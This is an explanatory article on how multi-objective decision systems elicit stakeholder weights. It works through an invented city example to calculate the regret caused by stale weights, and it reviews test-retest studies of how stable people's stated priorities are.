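# Keeping a deployed system's objective weights in line with stakeholders whose priorities change

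## What an elicited weight vector is and what is frozen at deployment

Many automated systems and formal decision procedures pursue several goals at once. A city service might want to treat districts fairly, let residents arrange things their own way, and limit its energy use. These goals conflict, so someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another. A common method is to ask the stakeholders, the people the system will affect, and convert their answers into a number for each goal, called a weight. The system's result on each goal is multiplied by its weight, and the products are added together. The weights usually stay fixed after the system goes live, even as people move, grow older and change their minds. Whoever runs the system then has to judge whether the old weights still represent the people it affects.

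An objective is one of the system's separately measured goals. A weight vector is the list of numbers that sets how much each objective counts. Elicitation is obtaining those numbers from people by having them compare, rank or rate outcomes. Frozen weights are weights that the operator leaves unchanged after deployment, even if those people or their priorities change.

### Adding up the objectives

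Linear scalarisation is the technical name for the adding-up. An option has a value v on each objective, each objective has a weight w, and the option's score is

S = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one.

In the invented example used throughout, a city service must choose among three policies, which its analysts have scored from 0 to 100 on equity, autonomy and sustainability. The weights elicited from residents are 0.5 for equity, 0.3 for autonomy and 0.2 for sustainability.

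| Policy | Equity (0.5) | Autonomy (0.3) | Sustainability (0.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 40 | 63 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 65 | 61 |
| C | 40 | 55 | 90 | 54.5 |

Policy A wins by two points, and the city deploys it.

The same sum is widely used in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on several rewards at once. According to de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, it is popular because the algorithms are simple and people can read the weights. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends giving each moral value its own reward component, for the related reason that this makes trade-offs explicit.

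A weighted sum has three limitations that asking people for new weights later does not fix. First, the UK government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* permits weighted averaging only where the objectives are mutually preference independent, meaning that a person can score the options on one objective without knowing how they did on the others. Most diners can rank the main dishes without seeing the wine list, but their ranking of the wines may well depend on the dish. Second, a weighted sum cannot enforce a strict priority, such as a rule that no gain in sustainability ever justifies a loss of equity. Third, some compromises can never win. If three options score (90, 30), (30, 90) and (55, 55) on two objectives, one of the lopsided options scores at least 60 under any weights, so the balanced option always loses, even though neither rival beats it on both objectives.

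### Three ways to obtain the weights

Many people find it easier to choose between two outcomes than to put a number on equity. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into weights. It supposes that a person tends to pick the option with the higher weighted score, and does so more reliably the wider the gap. For two options X and Y,

ln [P(choose X) / P(choose Y)] = β₁(X₁ − Y₁) + β₂(X₂ − Y₂) + … + βₙ(Xₙ − Yₙ),

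where each β is the person's unscaled weight on an objective and logistic regression finds the values that best fit the recorded choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, use this form for choices about which of two hypothetical patients, each described by eight features, should receive the only available kidney.

In the invented city, suppose the regression gives one resident coefficients of 0.05 for equity, 0.03 for autonomy and 0.02 for sustainability. Policy A beats B by 20 points on equity but trails it by 10 on autonomy and 25 on sustainability. The log-odds of her choosing A are 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the model predicts that she picks A about 55% of the time. Dividing each coefficient by their total gives the weight vector (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A neighbour with coefficients twice as large would pick A about 60% of the time but have the same vector,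 because the division preserves only the trade-off between objectives, not how decisively the person chose.

Many different weight vectors can fit the same few choices. Someone who prefers A to B has revealed only that 20 times her equity weight exceeds 10 times her autonomy weight plus 25 times her sustainability weight. Both (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) meet that condition. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) keeps the whole set of admissible vectors instead of picking one, and tests this on 80 evaluators, using between one and eight early comparisons from each. If no vector fits all of a person's answers, no weighted sum describes that person's preferences exactly. A system that runs on one fitted vector uses a single point from such a set, and the vector's decimals don't show how large the set was.

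In swing weighting, participants imagine each objective moving from the bottom of its scale to the top. They give 100 to the swing that matters most and score the others against it. If residents give equity 100, autonomy 60 and sustainability 40, dividing each score by the total of 200 gives the city weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each weight depends on the range of the scale as well as the importance of the objective. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, guidance updated in 2024 that supplements the UK Treasury's Green Book, states that weights must not come from importance alone. Safety matters enormously in a family car, for example, but deserves little weight if all the cars under review are about equally safe.

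In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), participants state how many times more important one objective is than another, on a scale from 1 to 9, and their answers fill a square table. The weights are the table's principal eigenvector, a list of positive numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table, scaled to sum to one. The factor by which the list grows is the eigenvalue. Saaty's *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* shows that this eigenvalue equals the number of objectives exactly when the answers are consistent, so any excess measures inconsistency. For example, if a resident rates equity at twice autonomy and autonomy at twice sustainability, she should rate equity at four times sustainability to be consistent. If she rates it at three times instead, the eigenvalue is about 3.009 rather than 3, and the weights for equity, autonomy and sustainability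 are about (0.54, 0.30, 0.16). The US organ transplant network used AHP in developing its lung allocation policy. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) cites this case and warns that poorly designed elicitation can distort community values.

### From many vectors to one

A city with thousands of residents needs a single weight vector, and the simplest way to get one is to average across residents. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Curriculum-Based Course Timetabling with Continuity Across Semesters* (2026) uses averages for a university timetable with 19 sub-objectives. It surveys students and lecturers separately, averages their importance scores (from zero to ten) within each group, and corrects for the typical size of each sub-objective in the model.

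In the workshop procedure that the UK manual describes, by contrast, participants write down their weights without discussion and then reveal them, and those with extreme figures explain their reasons. After a general discussion, a subset of participants, usually the decision maker or senior people with a broad view, sets the final weights. The weights later reported as the group's may therefore be the considered judgment of a few people.

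With AHP, analysts can pool the group's answers to each comparison and compute one set of priorities, or compute each person's priorities first and then combine them. Forman and Peniwati (1996), in *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, show that the two methods can give very different results. In their example, two people prefer the second of two options by 2 to 1 on one criterion and a third prefers the first by 99 to 1; the geometric mean of their answers is 2.91 to 1 for the first. An outlier has a similar effect on another criterion, and the pooled result ranks the first option higher, although each of the three people prefers the second overall. Forman and Peniwati accept pooling answers where members give up their own preferences for the good of an organisation, but want individual priorities combined where members hold different values.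 *My part is bigger than yours* (2024) reports a similar recommendation, that pooling suits experts who have already agreed on a common framework for assessment. Residents of a city seldom fit either description of a group suited to pooling, which is a reason to compute each person's weights first.

Even an accurate average can hide disagreement between groups. Suppose that half of the invented city's respondents are tenants with average weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and half are owners with (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which together average to the official vector. With the tenants' weights, A scores 66 and B scores 61. With the owners' weights, B scores 61 and A scores 60. The UK manual suggests carrying forward two or more sets of weights when no consensus emerges. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues,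 2026) goes further with an algorithm that groups people with similar preferences and learns a weight vector and a policy for each group. This helps when a system can treat groups differently, but a city that must run a single policy still has to choose one.

### What is frozen along with the numbers

The weights represent only the people who answered the questionnaire, not those who never received it or arrived later. They also depend on a fixed list of objectives. If residents come to care about noise, the vector has no entry for it, and because the weights sum to one, any weight given to a new entry must come from the others. The meaning of each objective is fixed as well. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume a near-consensus in a society about what each value means, and let people differ only in how much it counts. That may be reasonable at the start, but if a city's residents stop agreeing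 on what equity means, new weights will not resolve the disagreement.

A weight vector is almost meaningless without its measurement scales, which are the easiest part to overlook. The city's scores run on fixed scales from 0 to 100. Suppose a new analyst rescales them so that on each objective the worst of the three policies scores 0 and the best scores 100. This is a legitimate practice called local scaling. Policy A becomes (100, 0, 0), B becomes (50, 100, 50) and C becomes (0, 50, 100). If she keeps the old weights, A scores 50 and B scores 65, so the city switches policy although no resident has changed an opinion. The correct weights on the new scales are about (0.61, 0.09, 0.30), since the policies hardly differ on autonomy, and with those weights A still wins.

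An elicited weight vector depends partly on how the questions are asked. For *Stakeholder interviews with two MAVT preference elicitation philosophies*, Zheng and Lienert (2018) interviewed the same ten people twice about wastewater infrastructure in Switzerland, once with a variant of swing weighting and once with comparisons of hypothetical alternatives, from which they inferred weights for 19 objectives. The two methods pointed to similar best alternatives, but some individuals' preferences came out rather differently. Zheng and Lienert attribute this largely to people forming their preferences as they answered. If weights are later elicited with a different method, the whole difference therefore cannot be attributed to a change in the public's priorities.

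### Four things that can change afterwards

People's priorities can change. A tenant who once put equity first may, after some years of dealing with the service, care more about being left to make her own arrangements. She would then answer the same questions differently in the same situation.

Composition change occurs when the makeup of the population changes but each individual's priorities stay the same. If tenants fall from half of the invented city's residents to a quarter, the average weight vector moves from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.45, 0.35, 0.2).

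Circumstances can also change, and such a change is harder to tell apart from a change in priorities. The UK manual distinguishes means objectives from fundamental ones, which a person reaches by repeatedly asking why something matters. Residents may value low energy use mainly because it keeps their bills down. If energy prices double, they will want a larger weight on sustainability, even though they care about their household budgets no more than before. If prices then fall, the old weight may well be right again.

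Finally, the system may gain a new capability. If cheaper equipment raises policy B's sustainability from 65 to 80, B scores 64 on the original weights and overtakes A. The city then needs to rescore its options, but it doesn't need to ask residents for new weights. The UK manual allows a new option to score below 0 or above 100 so that the existing scales and weights remain valid.

The weights that the population would give today depend on its priorities, composition and circumstances. Preference drift is a lasting change in those weights, whatever the cause. Response instability is the tendency of people to answer the same question differently on different occasions, even without such a change.

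### Why systems usually ask once

Keswani and colleagues call one-time elicitation the "standard approach" to building morally aligned AI. Part of the reason is probably that decision analysts developed the methods for one-time decisions, such as choosing among five possible sites for American nuclear waste, after which nobody needs the weights. A deployed system uses weights elicited in the same way, but it keeps making decisions with them.

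Weights also stay fixed because eliciting them takes a lot of work. The Green Book supplement describes the process as time and resource intensive, calls for professionally competent facilitators, and allows at least half a day for all but the simplest workshops. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) describes individual interviews with only 11 stakeholders, but still shortens some of the questioning because participants have little time. Computing is less of an obstacle than it used to be, since engineers can now train an agent that takes the weight vector as an input and follows a new one without retraining.

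Theoretical work has not pursued the question either. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) assumes that a preference between two stretches of behaviour, under a given weight vector, stays the same over time. This assumption allows people's weights to change, but the theory takes the vector as given and does not consider its age. Practitioners have a better excuse for not considering it, because the UK manual reports that the results of such models are often remarkably insensitive to the weights.

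## How much change the old weights can bear

An operator can check how sensitive a particular system is to its weights before deploying it. The calculation uses only the elicited weights and each available policy's score on each objective. The operator doesn't have to forecast how residents' priorities will change, because the calculation gives the loss from each possible change.

### Regret and an upper limit on it

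Regret is the score lost, judged by the current weights, by acting on the old ones. Let w be the old weight vector and w′ the current one. Let v(old) be the value vector, or list of scores, of the policy that was best under w, and v(new) the value vector of the policy that is best under w′. A dot between two lists means multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. Then

regret = w′ · (v(new) − v(old)).

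Regret is zero while the old policy is still the best one, and it is never negative. Splitting w′ into the old weights plus the change in them gives

regret = (w′ − w) · (v(new) − v(old)) + w · (v(new) − v(old)).

The second term compares the two policies under the old weights. The old policy was best under those weights, so this term is zero or negative, and leaving it out can only make the right-hand side larger. Therefore

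regret ≤ (w′ − w) · (v(new) − v(old)).

The bound omits the old policy's lead over the new one under the old weights, so the exact regret is the bound minus that lead. The bound is most useful when an operator doesn't yet have full scores for every policy. For example, if no alternative differs from the current policy by more than 20 points on any objective, moving 0.1 of the weight from one objective to another can cause a regret of at most 0.1 × (20 + 20) = 4 points.

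The same arithmetic applies to decisions based on predictions, such as choosing a route from predicted travel times. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, prove that average regret is at most proportional to the average size of the prediction error. Their proof applies equally to numbers that were once right and are now out of date, although they study numbers that were wrong from the start.

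### The city's three policies

Suppose weight t moves from equity to sustainability, so that the invented city's weights become (0.5 − t, 0.3, 0.2 + t). Policy A then scores 63 − 40t, B scores 61 + 5t, and C scores 54.5 + 50t. A and B tie at t = 2/45 ≈ 0.044, and B and C tie at t = 6.5/45 ≈ 0.144. A is best below the first threshold, B between the two, and C above the second.

| t | A | B | C | Best | Regret of keeping A | Bound |
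|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 61 | 54.5 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 61 | 61.25 | 57 | B | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 59 | 61.5 | 59.5 | B | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 55 | 62 | 64.5 | C | 9.5 | 18 |

At t = 0.1, B's 20-point deficit on equity counts for 2 points less than before, and its 25-point advantage on sustainability counts for 2.5 points more. The bound is therefore 4.5, and subtracting A's original two-point lead leaves a regret of 2.5. Dividing this by the current weight on sustainability, 0.3, shows that keeping A is as bad as losing about 8 points of sustainability with no gain elsewhere.

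In this city, the old weights cause no loss until t passes 0.044, and the loss just beyond that point is tiny. The claim in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) that existing multi-objective methods "break when preference weights shift online" is therefore too strong here.

Still, 0.044 is a small shift, and it is the smallest that could displace A. The quickest way to favour B is to move weight from equity, where B trails A by most, to sustainability, where B leads by most. Each unit of weight moved this way closes the gap by 45 points. Rounding the weights to one decimal place could introduce an error of up to 0.05 in each, so the city's original choice between A and B was nearly a tie.

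The direction of a shift matters as much as its size. If 0.2 of the weight moves from sustainability to equity, A wins by 11 points and the regret is zero, although the weights have changed a great deal. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) reports a related result from a simulated driving task. It compares two ways of choosing which questions to ask a user. One recovered weights closer to the user's own, but the resulting driving was no better. An operator should therefore base alarm levels on regret, not on how far the weights have moved.

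Thresholds are easier to use when they refer to events that someone can observe. The city's tenants put more weight on equity than its owners do and less on autonomy, so a fall in the share of tenants moves the average weights from equity to autonomy. B overtakes A when that shift reaches 0.067, which happens when tenants fall from half the population to a sixth. If they fall only to a quarter, A still leads by half a point.

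### Thresholds for a few policies, curves for many

Each policy's score is a straight-line function of the weights, and the best available score follows whichever line is highest. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that these best scores form a surface made of flat pieces that bends only upwards. The regret of keeping A is the gap between that surface and A's own line. As t grows, the regret stays at zero, then rises by 45 points per unit of weight, then by 90 once C becomes the best policy. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) states that, under linear weights, some finite set of policies contains a best one for every weight vector, so the same pattern holds for systems with a very large choice of policies.

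The two leading policies score the same at a threshold, so an operator who switches slightly late loses almost nothing. Residents may still notice the switch, because equity drops from 80 to 60 at once.

Errors in the weights an operator installs can do more damage. El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, point out that the loss can jump when an estimate changes slightly. Suppose the true shift in the city is 0.2. If a new survey puts it at 0.04, the city keeps A and loses 9.5 points, but at 0.05 the city adopts B and loses only 2.5. A difference of 0.01 in the estimate changes the loss by seven points, which is a reason to be careful about revised weights that fall close to a threshold.

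A smooth range of options behaves differently. Imagine that the city could set a dial anywhere along a curve of trade-offs instead of choosing among three policies. At the best setting, a small turn of the dial gains about as much on one objective as it loses on another, so being slightly off costs very little. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, work out the case in which the attainable outcomes form part of a sphere of radius 1. If u and û are the current and old weight vectors, both rescaled to length 1, the best outcome under u is u itself and scores 1, while the old choice scores û · u. The regret is

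1 − û · u = ½‖û − u‖²,

or half the squared distance between the two vectors. With the city's starting weights and a trade-off surface of this shape, moving 0.05 from equity to sustainability costs about 0.6% of the best attainable score. Moving 0.1 costs 2.6%, and moving 0.2 costs 11%. Each doubling of the drift roughly quadruples the loss.

The pattern also holds for shapes other than the sphere. El Balghiti and colleagues show that when the set of attainable outcomes is curved, with no flat faces or sharp corners where the best outcomes lie, the best outcome moves at most in proportion to the change in weights. Since the bound on regret multiplies the change in weights by the change in outcomes, regret is at most proportional to the square of the change in weights.

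Average regret can also grow smoothly with the error when a system makes many separate yes-or-no decisions. In an example by Hu and colleagues, cases are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the right decision flips at 0, but the system flips at θ. It gets only the cases between 0 and θ wrong. Their share of the total and their average regret both grow in proportion to θ, so the average regret across all cases is ½θ². A service that uses its weights to settle thousands of individual requests is therefore likely to degrade gradually, whereas a city that picks one policy for everyone faces thresholds. Hu and colleagues also show that the outcome depends on near-ties, because a small enough error causes no regret if the best option in every case leads by a clear margin.

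Actual losses may be small even when the weights are badly wrong. Zilberstein and colleagues elicited weights for six outcomes of the US heart transplant system and trained an allocation policy to maximise the weighted score. The average weight on life years gained was 0.37, and the other five objectives shared the rest. In a simulation with data from April to December 2019, the trained policy scored 0.441 and the existing US policy scored 0.308. A simple rule that considers only life years, giving each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most, scored 0.430. The simple rule did well because its outcomes were close to the trained policy's on most objectives, and the bound is small whenever two policies have similar outcomes. But noticeably fewer socio-economically disadvantaged patients received transplants under the simple rule, 60.8% against 66.2% under the trained policy. Someone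 who gave most weight to that objective would see a larger loss.

### When the options or their ranges change

A low regret figure holds only for the policies used to calculate it. Zilberstein and colleagues note that the feasible outcomes of heart allocation may change with the patient population, donor supply and clinical practice, and that a regret bound for one set of outcomes does not generally apply to another. An accurate weight vector still applies when the outcomes change, provided the scales stay the same.

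The scales often change, and a swing weight depends on the range its scale covers. Suppose new equipment doubles the range of energy savings the city can achieve, and an analyst redraws the sustainability scale so that 100 stands for the new maximum. The full swing now covers twice as much energy, so if residents value each unit saved as before, the unscaled weight on sustainability must double from 0.2 to 0.4. The three weights then add to 1.2, and dividing each by that total gives about (0.417, 0.25, 0.333).

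Keeping the weights at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) on the new scale would halve the value of every unit of energy saved, although nobody had decided to do that. Suppose the equipment makes possible a policy D that scores 45 on equity, 50 on autonomy and 95 on the new sustainability scale, where policy A's score falls from 40 to 20. With the old weights, A scores 59 and D scores 56.5. With the corrected weights, A scores 52.5 and D scores about 62.9. Choosing A because of the old weights would therefore lose the city more than 10 points, measured with the corrected weights, even though its residents' priorities hadn't changed.

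This correction assumes that the second half of the range is worth as much per unit as the first. If residents care less about further savings once the city has made the large ones, 0.333 is too high, and someone has to ask them about the new range. Keeping the original scale and giving D a score of 190 avoids the arithmetic error but depends on the same assumption.

Scales that run from the worst current option to the best are particularly fragile, because adding or removing an option can move their endpoints. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) reviews cases in the analytic hierarchy process where an option that should make no difference, such as a near-duplicate of an existing one, changes the order of the others. Defining both endpoints of each scale in physical units, such as megawatt-hours per year, keeps them from moving accidentally.

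### What no weight vector can express

Some changes in what residents want have no counterpart in the weights, so a calculation that only varies the weights will miss them.

One such case is a balanced compromise in a gap between more extreme options, like the (55, 55) that always loses to (90, 30) or (30, 90). As the weight on the first objective rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the system swings from one extreme to the other and each objective moves by 60 points, yet the calculated regret of not switching is only 1.2 points. Residents who want neither extreme would find both outcomes poor, and re-eliciting their weights would not help. Mixing policies sometimes does help. For example, running each extreme policy half the time averages (60, 60), which beats the compromise on both objectives. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) uses the general fact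 that randomised policies fill in such gaps. Mixing suits decisions that recur every week, but a city choosing where to put a single depot can't average two sites.

Strict priorities cause a different problem, because a weight vector can satisfy a rule for years by coincidence. Suppose residents insist that equity never fall below 50. Policies A and B both comply, so nobody notices that the rule is missing from the system. Once t passes 0.144, the system selects C, which scores 40 on equity. If the city writes the rule down as a constraint, C is excluded, B is best at every t above 0.044, and the regret of keeping A at t = 0.2 is 7 points instead of 9.5. In Masters and colleagues' model of an AI system that manages projects, the stakeholder's preference weights can change over time, but hard constraints must always hold. They enforce the constraints through penalties, which works only if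 a penalty exceeds anything the system could gain by violating the constraint. On 0-to-100 scales with weights that sum to one, any penalty above 100 is enough.

A missing objective is the hardest of these problems to spot. Suppose residents come to put 0.2 of their weight on noise, taking it proportionally from equity, autonomy and sustainability, and that B is 40 points quieter than A while C is no quieter than A. The ratios between the original three objectives stay the same, so a questionnaire about them would show no drift. Yet A's original two-point lead over B shrinks to 1.6 points and noise gives B an extra 8, so B is now ahead by 6.4 points, which is the regret. The regret formula covers this case as long as noise is already listed with a weight of zero and someone has measured it.

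Zilberstein and colleagues have some evidence on how much accuracy a weighted sum loses in practice. After eliciting weights from 26 volunteers in academic communities, they asked each volunteer to make ten more comparisons. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 91.2% after allowing for near-ties of up to 0.1 in the score. For the 13 participants who had explained their choices in writing, the weights predicted 82.3% of the answers, while large language models that read the explanations predicted at most 79.2%. The sample is small, but the results suggest that most of the errors came from close calls rather than from rules that a weighted sum cannot represent.

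### Drawing up a sensitivity table before deployment

A common test changes one weight at a time. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026) compares 85 retired coal sites that might host fusion plants. For each of the 3,570 pairs of sites, it calculates the smallest percentage change in each criterion's weight that would reverse the pair's ranking. The method divides the gap between the two sites' overall scores by the gap between their scores on that criterion. For A and B on sustainability, this gives 2 ÷ 25 = 0.08, a 40% increase in the original weight. An operator who has already chosen an option needs to check only the pairs that include it, which would be 84 for the coal sites.

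Tests should both raise and lower a weight, because the two changes can affect a ranking by different amounts. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025), a survey, ranks papers on five equally weighted criteria. Lowering one criterion's weight from 0.2 to 0.1 reduced the agreement between the old and new rankings to 0.733, where 1 means an identical order. Raising it to 0.3 reduced the agreement only to 0.943.

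Both tests can make a choice look safer than it is. If the weight on sustainability rises and the other two weights shrink proportionally, B overtakes A after a rise of 0.059, but a rise of 0.044 is enough if all the added weight comes from equity. Moving weight between specific pairs of objectives is a better test.

1. Score every policy that the system could adopt, on scales with fixed physical endpoints. Include objectives that people may come to care about, with a weight of zero.
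2. Remove policies that break a strict rule. Unless the system can adopt compromises by some other route, also remove those that no weights could make best. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) identifies the policies that remain as those on the convex hull, the outer boundary of the attainable scores.
3. For each direction in which weight could move, divide the deployed policy's lead over each rival by the rate at which the gap closes. The smallest result is the first threshold.
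4. Calculate the regret for a moderate shift and for the largest one that seems plausible.
5. Decide how much regret is tolerable, expressed in points on a familiar objective, and mark the rows that exceed it. Repeat the exercise whenever a policy, scale or rule changes.

For the invented city, with policy A deployed, the table looks like this.

| Weight moves from → to | First threshold | Regret at 0.1 | Regret at 0.2 |
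|---|---|---|---|
| Equity → sustainability | 0.044 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Equity → autonomy | 0.067 | 1 | 4 |
| Autonomy → sustainability | 0.133 | 0 | 1 |
| All three → noise | 0.048 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
| Any of the three reverse directions | none | 0 | 0 |

A policy with a low threshold can still be the best one to deploy. Analysts usually compare policies under uncertain weights by maximum regret, the largest loss each could suffer under any plausible weights. If up to 0.1 of the weight could move between any of the three original objectives, the maximum regret is 2.5 for A, 6.5 for B and 17.5 for C. A is still the safest choice, but the city should watch for weight shifting away from equity.

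## How far stated priorities move when people are asked again

In the invented city's sensitivity table, the smallest shift that would displace policy A is 0.044 of the weight. To learn whether real priorities move that far, researchers have asked the same people the same questions again after minutes, days, months and, in one case, two years. At every interval, many answers changed. Working out why is harder, and it matters because an operator needs new weights if people's priorities have moved but not if they merely found the question difficult.

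### Four reasons for a different answer

A person may answer differently when asked again because of noise, where her priorities are constant but the case is close or her attention slips. The questions themselves may also help her work out what she thinks about a subject she had never considered. Fatigue may lead her to ignore part of the information. Or her priorities may really have changed since the last time.

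Noise alone can change many answers. The resident picks policy A over B 55% of the time, so if the city asks her twice, the chance that her answers differ is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 49.5%, even though her weights haven't changed. Her coefficients also imply that she picks A over C 70% of the time, which gives a 42% chance of two different answers. If she favours one option 95% of the time, the chance is 9.5%.

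Each of the four causes should leave a somewhat different trace.

| Cause | Answers most likely to change | Effect of a longer gap | Effect of more practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Close calls | None | None |
| Learning | Early ones | Little | Changes become rarer |
| Fatigue | Those late in a session | Rest removes it | Changes become more common |
| Changed priorities | Those that depend on the objectives concerned | Changes accumulate | None |

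### Five sessions of choosing between kidney patients

The most detailed evidence on moral choices comes from the kidney allocation study by Keswani and colleagues, which recruited 1,410 people for five sessions over at most two weeks. Of these, 1,227 passed the attention checks, but only 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 in all five. The results describe those 404, who may well be more careful than the people who dropped out.

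Each session contained 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise them. In the two easiest of these six, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, while in the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

Response instability is how often a participant gave their less common answer to a repeated case. It averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the case, and was higher when the case's features favored different answers.

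Answers were less stable than those percentages suggest. Participants saw each repeated case between six and ten times, and instability is measured against each participant's majority answer. Someone who tossed a coin every time would therefore have an expected instability of about 34% over six presentations and 38% over ten, rather than 50%. An average of 20% on a hard case is more than half the level expected from pure chance. The share of answers that differ between two surveys can also be higher than 20%. If someone gives her usual answer eight times out of ten, two of those ten answers drawn at random will differ 36% of the time.

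Instability was higher for cases where a participant's fitted weights scored the options almost equally, for participants who used many features, and for those who took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is more than random noise. The link with close calls doesn't support that conclusion, since constant weights plus random error would also produce more instability in those cases.

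Model stability is meant to capture changes in how a person decides, not just in single answers. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each participant's answers in each session, had the models predict choices in 10,000 random comparisons, and measured how often two sessions' models agreed. They corrected for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

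Two models that agree on 80% of cases when chance alone would give 50% score 0.6. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but only slightly. The rank correlation was −0.12, so the time gap accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in ranks. (Keswani and colleagues call the correlation positive in their text, which must be a slip, since falling agreement requires a negative one.)

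They then split the participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups.

| People | Repeated answers | Session models | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | Steadier | Steadier | Few, and fewer over time |
| 49 | Steadier | Less steady | More at the start, then fewer |
| 55 | Less steady | Steadier | Many throughout |
| 153 | Less steady | Less steady | The most, throughout |

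The dividing lines are medians, so about half the participants had to count as unsteady on each measure, however steady people are in general. The table is therefore more useful for its patterns than for its head counts. The 55 people with changing answers and steady models seem to have had constant priorities and answered with some noise. The 196 people with steadier answers focused on fewer features as the sessions went on, which could be due to learning or fatigue.

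For the 153 least steady people, Keswani and colleagues report large and growing changes in the importance of individual features, with a correlation of 0.74 between the total change and the session number. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because their measure adds up the squared changes from one session to the next. The total can therefore never fall, and random error in each session's model is enough to raise it.

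People who contradicted themselves more often were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 participants who did so most often with the 147 who did so least. A neural-network version of the Bradley–Terry model, trained on 80% of each person's answers and tested on the rest, had an error rate 0.16 higher for the less consistent group. With a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on half of everyone's pooled answers, the difference was 0.05. Neither figure shows that models go out of date, because people who contradict themselves are hard to predict however recent the model is.

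A better test of ageing was to train a model on one session and track its errors through the later ones. Among the 153, errors rose with the number of questions since training when the training data came from session 1, 3 or 4, and the trend for session 2 narrowly missed statistical significance. The increase was smaller in the other groups. Growing carelessness could explain a rising error rate, though constant noise could not. Training on a middle session and predicting both earlier and later answers could separate carelessness from changed priorities. If priorities were moving, errors would rise towards both the first and last sessions. If people were only becoming careless, the earliest answers would be the easiest to predict.

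### How much is error in the fitted model

Two models fitted to 60 answers each from the same person will disagree somewhat even if that person's priorities stay the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how much in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Their two kidney studies were smaller but held ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed only participants who answered at least half of the questions, which left 19 of the 30 people recruited for one study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the other.

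For comparison, the researchers simulated a perfectly consistent decision maker who follows a strict list of rules. In the larger study, the kidney goes to whoever has waited longer, with ties going to whoever has more elderly dependents, and so on. They generated this decision maker's answers to the participants' questions and fitted models to them session by session. Those models agreed with one another on about 88% of all possible comparisons, compared with about 80% for the models of real participants.

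About 12 of the 20 points of disagreement between a person's session models would appear even if the person decided with perfect consistency. Boerstler and colleagues take the other 8 points as evidence that people changed how they decided. That reading seems too strong, because the invented decision maker used for comparison never wavers between two patients. A person with constant priorities who wavers on close calls would also score below the invented decision maker's 88%, so the 8 points may not reflect any change in priorities.

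They also report that models of different people agreed 73–75% of the time, only about 6 points less than models of the same person on different days. But each model in the comparison between people used all of a participant's sessions, up to ten times as much data as a single-session model. If the models were equally precise, the gap would probably be larger.

The repeated cases point to close calls as the main cause. When nearly everyone favoured the same patient, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial cases in the larger study, they did so 86–88% of the time, and only 5 of the 52 were perfectly steady on every repeated case. Boerstler and colleagues checked several other explanations:

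- Slips of the hand were rare. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change fewer than 2% of their answers to repeated cases.
- Haste doesn't fit either. Answers that departed from a participant's usual choice took longer, for example 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1 on one controversial case.
- The amount of information mattered little. One easy case differed on all five features, just like the controversial ones, and was 99% stable.

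On the controversial cases, participants' answers were more stable when their own weights gave the two patients more widely separated scores (rank correlation 0.54). Boerstler and colleagues point out that some participants may have been indifferent. Someone who considers two patients equally deserving can choose differently on different days without being inconsistent.

### Six months to two years

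Two weeks is a short time for values to change. Environmental economists have waited longer, usually using choice experiments, in which people choose between policies that differ in benefits and cost. In *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016) asked 1,000 Swiss residents about removing traces of medicines, pesticides and other chemicals from wastewater. Each person answered six questions, each offering two policies and a no-change option. The researchers sent everyone the same questions 6 and 24 months later. During the first survey, they also repeated one question after a few minutes for 250 people.

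| Time between answers | Share choosing the same option |
|---|---|
| A few minutes | 80% |
| 6 months | 63% |
| 18 months | 61% |
| 24 months | 59% |

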